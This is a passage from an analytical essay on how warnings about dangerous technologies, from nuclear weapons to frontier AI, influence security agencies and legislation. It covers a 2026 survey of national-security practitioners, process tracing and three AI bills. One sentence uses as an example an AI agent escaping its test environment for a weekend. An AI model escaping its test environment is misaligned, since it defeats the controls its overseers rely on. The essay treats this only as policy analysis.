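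The third argument is the strongest, because a country that wins the race could still suffer from a pathogen or a runaway system that its own companies helped to create. The first argument can support either side. If leads disappear within months, there is little point in sacrificing safety for one, but a country that slows down alone could fall behind just as quickly. The second is the weakest, because much of the research on how rules affect innovation concerns environmental law, and a limit on training AI models might work quite differently from a limit on car emissions.

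### How a warning can start a race

A warning about a dangerous technology often includes the claim that an enemy is already building it. In a 2022 essay, *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield examined two cases in which intelligent, well-meaning people believed this and were wrong. In one, Leo Szilard helped start the American bomb programme because he feared a German one, but in 1942 German officials decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb. The Americans learned this two years later, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project over it.

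The other case is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s. He and his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union would soon have enough long-range missiles to destroy America's nuclear forces in a surprise attack. Ellsberg later wrote that in 1961 he learned the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about 40. By then the fear of a "missile gap" had helped justify a large American build-up.

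Belfield advises people who worry about AI to check whether a race exists before they help start one. Szilard's fear was reasonable in 1939, when he had no way to check. The greater failure was continuing the work after the original reason for it had gone. Secrecy made such mistakes more likely in both cases because few people could see the evidence that would have corrected them.

AI differs from these cases in that Chinese companies publish many of their models, so anybody can see that they are competing with American ones. It is much less clear that China's government is set on reaching superintelligence first or would refuse any limits. Belfield's warning applies better to those assumptions.

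Some warnings about AI have already become arguments for racing to build it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay about the dangers of superintelligence. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the essay as a national security text because it presents China as the threat. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

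Experts disagree about how dangerous such a race would be. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Karl Mueller adds that a government might attack a rival's AI facilities because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Sarah Kreps takes nearly the opposite view, that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far the others have got, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Her argument depends on openness, which governments that treat AI as a military secret are unlikely to provide.

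### How a warning can advertise a weapon

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for The Wall Street Journal, bought two computers in Kabul that al-Qaeda had used. He described their contents in The Atlantic in September 2004. They included a memo from April 1999 in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that the group became aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make.

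American officials had been saying this publicly. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to devastate a city. President Clinton spoke about germ attacks in January 1999, three months before the memo. Nobody can tell which statements Zawahiri had in mind. Al-Qaeda had reportedly tried to buy uranium in the early 1990s, so its interest in mass killing predated these warnings, and its biological programme seems to have achieved little. Still, the memo is unusually direct evidence that a warning can reach the wrong audience.

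Staying silent would also have had a drawback, because the same alarm helped to fund the national stockpile of vaccines and drugs. But officials could probably have won that money without saying publicly how easy the weapons were to make. People who warn about AI and biology face a similar choice between public and private warnings. Rocco Casagrande showed his test tubes to White House officials in private, which revealed much less to potential attackers than a television appearance would have, at least until the press reported it.

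### Whether to engage security agencies at all

*The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy* (Leung and Baum, 2018) is the transcript of a debate on this subject at the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference. Jade Leung, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, urged great caution. She thought security agencies were more capable of obtaining or building dangerous AI than people assumed, and she saw no precedent for their adopting a long-term warning without turning it into a search for military advantage.

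Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied that officials had already heard that AI might take over the world, and mostly did not believe it. He preferred to talk to them about AI that behaves unpredictably and causes unintended harm, a concern that applied equally to the weapons they already had. He introduced the subject through nuclear weapons, because people who work on them are used to thinking about rare but terrible events. His example was a new American stealth bomber that would be able to fly without a crew. The Air Force was expected to keep people on board for nuclear missions in case something went wrong. That expected precaution is also evidence that military institutions can take accidents with their own weapons seriously.

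An audience member with friends at military think tanks said some people there would listen thoughtfully, but it was hard to reach them without also reaching the wrong people. Leung doubted that outsiders could choose their listeners or control what happened as a message moved up the hierarchy. She worried less about information on risks, because she thought an official who didn't care about a risk would simply ignore it. The al-Qaeda memo suggests that her view is too optimistic once a warning becomes public. Baum's answer was to get to know people first and find out who reports to whom.

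Security agencies appeal to someone with a warning for three main reasons. They have expertise that outsiders lack, as Anthropic found when it needed nuclear specialists to judge its models' answers. They have the authority to classify information and restrict exports. Intelligence services can also watch foreign programmes that no campaigner could visit.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check what an agency does, as with the unpublished testing scheme of August 2026. An agency with expertise in weapons may start to see the technology as a weapon. The more it learns about a foreign programme, the stronger its case for competing may become.

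Since 2018, agencies have come to use advanced AI every day, so refusing to talk to them would no longer keep them from discovering it. Leung later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government. Deciding what to ask an agency for is now more useful than debating whether to talk to it. Agencies that deal with theft, hacking and biological weapons can act on a warning with powers they already have. A defence ministry is a poor place to start for anyone who wants to slow AI research, because its job is to stay ahead of rivals.

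### The complaint about military AI already in use

In September 2026 The Intercept published a complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the failures of military AI already in use. These systems can do serious harm without being especially intelligent. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, even though officers knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists.

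People can worry about both catastrophic and immediate harms from AI. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI and human extinction became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. The experiments involved members of the public, so they can't show how a busy congressional office divides its time.

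Fear of extinction is also unlikely to explain why the Pentagon neglects present failures, for example by understaffing its office for responsible AI, because its leaders dismiss the idea. The complaint is more persuasive about companies, which can appear responsible by warning of a future catastrophe while supplying the armed forces with systems that make mistakes today. Many remedies address both dangers, including independent tests, prompt reports of failures and a person who can stop the system. Representative Valerie Foushee proposed a review of catastrophic risks from the Pentagon's own use of AI, which would have made the department look for some of these failures itself.

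## What practitioners believe and how far engagement has changed policy

What security officials say publicly about AI, in speeches and official documents, may differ from what they believe. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank, asked people in the field for their views in confidence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, funded the work.

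### The practitioner survey

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers collected from 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of that group had worked at the Pentagon and about a third in the Executive Office of the President. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Most of the 111 answered online, and 16 were interviewed. IST offered each person $150 for completing more than 70 questions.

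Respondents were asked to pick the three greatest threats from AI to national security, and 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51 per cent. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI tied for third, with 39 per cent each.

The median respondent saw a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Respondents thought mass death much less likely. About a quarter saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent.

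Almost all respondents (96 per cent) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 61 per cent wanted the United States to seek arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. But among ways of reducing catastrophic risk, they rated international coordination lowest and testing of models highest. Asked to weigh safety against speed, 32 per cent leaned towards safety, 29 per cent leaned towards faster development, and 38 per cent chose "balanced".

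### How far to trust the numbers

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, without trying to draw a representative sample. More than 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and more named technology policy than defence as an area of expertise. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI important. People who do not take loss of control seriously are also less likely to spend 50 minutes answering questions about it.

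If the 239 people who were invited but did not finish the survey had all put the chance of losing control at 5 per cent, the median for all 350 would be 5 per cent instead of 33. The 5 per cent is only an example, since nobody knows what they would have answered. But the survey is much better evidence about security experts who already work on AI than about the colonels and budget officials who don't.

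The wording of the loss-of-control question is another problem. The published report doesn't print the full question, but describes it as being about AI operating "outside human control". The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds "with no way to regain it". An AI agent that escapes its test environment for a weekend fits only the first description. Many respondents may have had this milder kind of event in mind, which would explain why they considered loss of control fairly likely but mass death unlikely. The press release also mistakenly states that 33 per cent of respondents expected the event, when the median respondent gave it a 33 per cent probability.

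IST gave most prominence to its finding that 61 per cent of people put the risk of catastrophe at or above the limit they thought society should accept. That figure covers only the 56 people who gave a usable answer to both questions, and they chose from ranges instead of naming exact figures. About 25 of them put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 put it in the same range and 22 put it lower. The 9 could have seen the risk as either above or below their limit. So fewer than half of the 56, and fewer than a quarter of all respondents, clearly judged the risk to be higher than society should accept.

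The survey's timing probably biases the results in the other direction. It closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so it doesn't reflect changes of mind caused by the summer's incidents.

In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, fictional officials ranked runaway AI below China. The survey partly agrees with this, since adversaries came first by a wide margin. But the practitioners surveyed did not dismiss loss of control, so anyone briefing people like them can probably skip introducing the risk and start with what an agency should do.

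### How to trace influence

A one-time survey can't show who persuaded the respondents or whether their beliefs affected policy. Historians and political scientists investigate those questions by following a decision back through the records, a method known as process tracing.

Timing is the easiest thing to check, and it can rule out a cause. Thomas Cochran's seismic stations, for example, could not have caused the Soviet test moratorium, because they were set up after it began. But a warning that came before a decision may still not have influenced it.

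Documents are more useful, especially those that people wrote before they knew the outcome. Rep. Whitesides's office states that the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to the open letter that AI company employees published in July 2026. The bill would have the government's AI testing centre track how far AI systems develop their own successors, which was the subject of the letter. This is good evidence that the letter led to a bill, though not to a law. General thanks are weaker evidence, because politicians often thank people who changed nothing. For example, in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters credits "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving another AI bill.

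The strength of such evidence depends on how much more often it appears when a warning mattered than when it didn't. As an invented example, if politicians thank 90 per cent of the experts who changed a policy and 60 per cent of those who did not, a thank-you is 1.5 times as likely when the expert mattered. A historian who started at 50 per cent confidence that an expert mattered should move only to 60 per cent after finding one. If a sentence copied from an expert's draft turns up in 30 per cent of the cases where the expert mattered and 3 per cent of the others, it is ten times as likely when the expert mattered, and finding one should move the historian from 50 to about 91 per cent. Failing to find a copied sentence would prove little, since even influential experts usually leave no such trace.

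A historian also has to consider what else could have produced the same decision, and then look for evidence that distinguishes between the two explanations. One such piece of evidence was that President Nixon's policy left out tear gas, despite Matthew Meselson's arguments.

The hardest way to check whether engagement changed policy is to compare successful warnings with similar ones that failed, because people rarely think to keep records of the failures. The Nunn–Lugar programme is an exception, since it can be compared with the proposal that failed just before it.

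### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous fires, whose smoke could darken the sky over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues then calculated how the smoke would affect temperatures. Soot high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight, so the upper air warms while the ground cools. Rain removes soot from the lower air within days or weeks, but soot above the rain clouds can stay up much longer. In the team's main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in the middle of continents fell to between −15°C and −25°C. Even 100 megatons dropped on cities could bring months of frost.

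On 30 October 1983, almost two months before *Science* published the nuclear winter results, Sagan, an astronomer and television celebrity, described them in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. A conference in Washington followed the next day, with a satellite link to scientists in Moscow. On 20 November he explained nuclear winter on the televised discussion that followed *The Day After*. In *Foreign Affairs* he asked the superpowers to cut their arsenals by around nine-tenths, to below the level that could trigger the effect, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads.

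Sagan got a great deal of attention. Congress ordered the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to report on nuclear winter and what it meant for policy. Several agencies started a joint research programme, though it was small by Pentagon standards.

In his 17-page report of March 1985, Weinberger accepted that a nuclear war might severely cool the climate, stressed how uncertain the calculations were, and accused Soviet scientists of using the subject for propaganda. He concluded that American policy was already right, because the best protection against nuclear winter was to prevent war, and he believed that new weapons and President Reagan's planned missile defence did that. As the dissertation *Containing science* describes, officials had again used a critic's argument to support existing policy.

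Sagan's supporters could later quote two leaders. In a February 1985 interview with The New York Times, Reagan recalled the year without a summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the 1800s and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that. In 2000, Mikhail Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act.

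The timing weakens the case that nuclear winter influenced Reagan. He had said in April 1982, 18 months before Sagan's article, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. His announcement of a missile defence plan in March 1983 and the House of Representatives' resolution for a nuclear freeze that May also came before the article. Nuclear winter gave Reagan a vivid new reason for something he already believed. The dates do fit for Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, when the theory was well known.

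There is little documentary evidence that the models influenced Gorbachev. He made his remark about 15 years after the events, to an interviewer interested in the environment, and he had good reason to remember himself as moved by science and morality. Notes from a Politburo meeting in which he cited the models before making an offer to the Americans would be far stronger evidence. The treaties also don't seem to reflect Sagan's influence. The 1987 treaty removed medium-range missiles, a small part of both arsenals, and the 1991 treaty still allowed each side 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules, well above Sagan's threshold.

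Any of several other factors could have led to cuts in nuclear arsenals, even without the theory of nuclear winter. The Soviet economy was failing, Reagan disliked nuclear weapons, and the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 showed Gorbachev what radioactive fallout from a single reactor could do.

The best comparison is with a 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which warned that a large nuclear war could destroy 30 to 70 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere's ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light harmful to living things. This danger was also worldwide and would also hurt the attacker, and the Academy had more authority than Sagan's five scientists, yet the report changed little. Sagan's campaign probably explains some of the difference in attention, but 1983 was also a far more frightening year, with new American missiles arriving in Europe and large protests against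 them.

The science became less certain as the campaign went on. The first model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to supply warmth. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which people began to call nuclear autumn. Because Sagan had publicized the first results early, this ordinary correction looked like a retreat. Later models have again projected long cold periods, and the amount of soot that burning cities would produce remains in dispute.

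I think the nuclear winter studies attracted attention and a little research money, and possibly changed Gorbachev's beliefs. No published record links them to a decision about a weapon.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the same questions to the main cases from the earlier sections. Rival explanations are relevant only to cases where policy changed.

| Case | What was asked | Level of influence reached | Strongest rival explanation |
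| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Einstein–Szilard letter, 1939 | Contact with physicists, uranium ore, research funds | Attention, new organisation, a little money | British research would probably have alerted Washington anyway |
| MAUD report, 1941 | A project to build the bomb | Changed decision | Vannevar Bush already had Roosevelt's trust and a research organisation |
| Bohr and Franck, 1944–45 | Openness with other states; a demonstration of the bomb | Attention | No change to explain |
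| SIGMA war games, 1964 | Nothing; they tested a bombing plan | Attention | No change to explain |
| Pugwash, 1964–72 | Limits on missile defence | Changed belief, perhaps a changed decision | The American lead in technology |
| Meselson, 1969–70 | An end to biological and toxin weapons | Changed decision | The armed forces hardly wanted germ weapons |
| *WarGames*, 1983 | Nothing; it was a film | Attention, changed decision | Specialists already wanted stronger rules |
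| Nuclear winter, 1983–85 | Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals | Attention, a little money, perhaps changed belief | Soviet economic decline and Reagan's existing views |
| Seismic stations, 1986 | Access to the Soviet test site | Changed decision | Gorbachev already wanted a test ban |
| Nunn–Lugar, 1991 | Funds to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons | Money, changed decision | The failed coup and warnings from Soviet visitors |
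| Neff's uranium sale, 1991 | Fuel made from warhead uranium | Changed decision | Russia needed money |
| JASON on nuclear tests, 1995 | Advice on whether small tests were useful | Changed decision | Clinton already wanted a complete ban |
| Eligible Receiver, 1997 | Better defence of military networks | Changed belief, new organisation | The real break-in of February 1998 |
| Biodefence meeting, 1998 | A stockpile of vaccines and drugs | Money | The Tokyo gas attack and other scares |
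| Dark Winter, 2001 | Vaccine and response plans | Attention, perhaps changed belief | The anthrax letters and the coming war with Iraq |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | More research money and new laws | Money, changed decisions | Congress already wanted to spend more |
| Casagrande's test tubes, 2023 | Action on AI and biological weapons | Changed decision, later revoked | Other people gave the same warning |
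| RAND and Biden's AI order, 2023 | Six recommendations | Changed decision, later revoked | White House staff already shared the aims |
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | Licences to train powerful models | Attention | No change to explain |
| Brookings–Tsinghua talks, to 2024 | Human control of nuclear decisions | Perhaps a changed decision | Official negotiators wanted the same wording |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency, 2025 | Response plans and ways to analyse unfamiliar models | Attention | No change to explain |
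| ControlAI's briefings, 2025–26 | A ban on superintelligence | Attention, perhaps changed belief | Supporters may have agreed beforehand |
| Mythos warning, 2026 | Preparation for AI hacking | New organisation, changed decision | Agencies already had a duty to stop hacking |
| Amazon's report on Fable 5, 2026 | Repair of a model's safeguards | Changed decision, reversed in 18 days | The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic |
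| July letter and Amodei's essay, 2026 | The means to pace AI research | Attention and draft bills | The July break-ins and worried voters |

The table makes engagement look more effective than it was, because most of these cases became known through their results. The levels also group together changes of very different sizes. "Changed decision", for example, covers both the removal of thousands of warheads and a joint statement that required neither country to give anything up. For some early cases, the main evidence still comes from the people who took part, which is one reason Adler and Wilson can disagree so sharply about the same advisers.

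### Three bills in Congress

Congress has received much of the recent engagement on AI, so it is a good place to test whether that engagement has changed policy. By 4 December 2026 its members had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI, and none was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

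Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. Both would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people.

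Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act takes up the July letter's main request. It would let the government's AI testing centre require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the President signed it on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, six months before the date by which Daniel Kokotajlo gives even odds that companies will have automated their research.

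Legislators have adopted the campaigners' word "catastrophic" but apply it to much smaller events. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), since revised, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The practitioner survey set its threshold at 10 million deaths, while the bill's is closer to the toll of a bad industrial accident. The lower threshold may be sensible, because a regulator can learn from accidents of that size and could not reasonably wait for one that kills millions. But a company could meet such a standard without doing much about the risks that most worry the signers of the July letter.

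The bills' prospects improved in November. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their Senate total is still four short of the 60 votes that most bills need there. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two thirds of each chamber, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues also report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

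The Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). States have moved faster. California's safety law for large AI developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027 (Tam, *United States*).

It is hard to say how much of this comes from briefings and letters, because voters were also alarmed. The Associated Press reports a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, though many of them were probably thinking about electricity bills. Legislators who wanted to be re-elected had reason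 to support some kind of AI legislation even if they never met a campaigner. Engagement more likely affected what the legislation contains, since few voters would have asked for limits on how fast capabilities grow.

### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

The Pentagon has principles, a strategy and an office for using AI responsibly, so it shows what can happen after a warning has led to a new organisation. In its October audit, GAO found only three of the office's ten posts filled. It also surveyed the officials in charge of ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not follow the department's guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone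 would monitor the system once it was in use.

The review covered ten projects, too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage, when monitoring plans might reasonably be missing. Most had at least begun to follow the guidelines. The guidelines were issued as a memo in 2021. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they were not a department instruction, so officials could ignore them without breaking a rule.

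Oliverio reports that four parts of the department told the auditors they had run into problems while the office's working council was not meeting, and that more collaboration could have helped solve them. Officials said they had been busy writing guidance on generative AI, which suggests the office was more understaffed than idle.

The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days later. It has made little more progress on older advice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon could not fully identify the members of its AI workforce. Almost three years later, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to fix this, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

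Congress prompted the audit through a Senate report on the defence act for 2025. The auditors answered legislators' questions, but neither the questions nor the answers could make the Pentagon hire anybody. Congress could do so by writing the posts into law and withholding money until the department filled them.

### Stated concern and action

In their foreword to the practitioner survey, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired general Jack Shanahan describe a "gap between judgment and action". They believe the security community has already judged AI correctly but its institutions have failed to act. The gap is real, but some of the people who are worried may not be the ones able to act. The survey's published results don't separate serving officials from former ones, and former officials who fear loss of control no longer have budgets to spend on it. Serving officials may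 share the fear but keep quiet, as former colleagues told The New York Times.

Trump, the most senior official, has by contrast taken more action on AI than his stated concern would predict. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that he had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". Yet his administration set up classified tests of AI models, obtained the September accord and formed the October task force.

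Hashim and colleagues report that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The accord had made the audits voluntary and set no date for them, so the deadline brings them slightly closer to being required. However, the task force has no legal power to act if a company misses the deadline.
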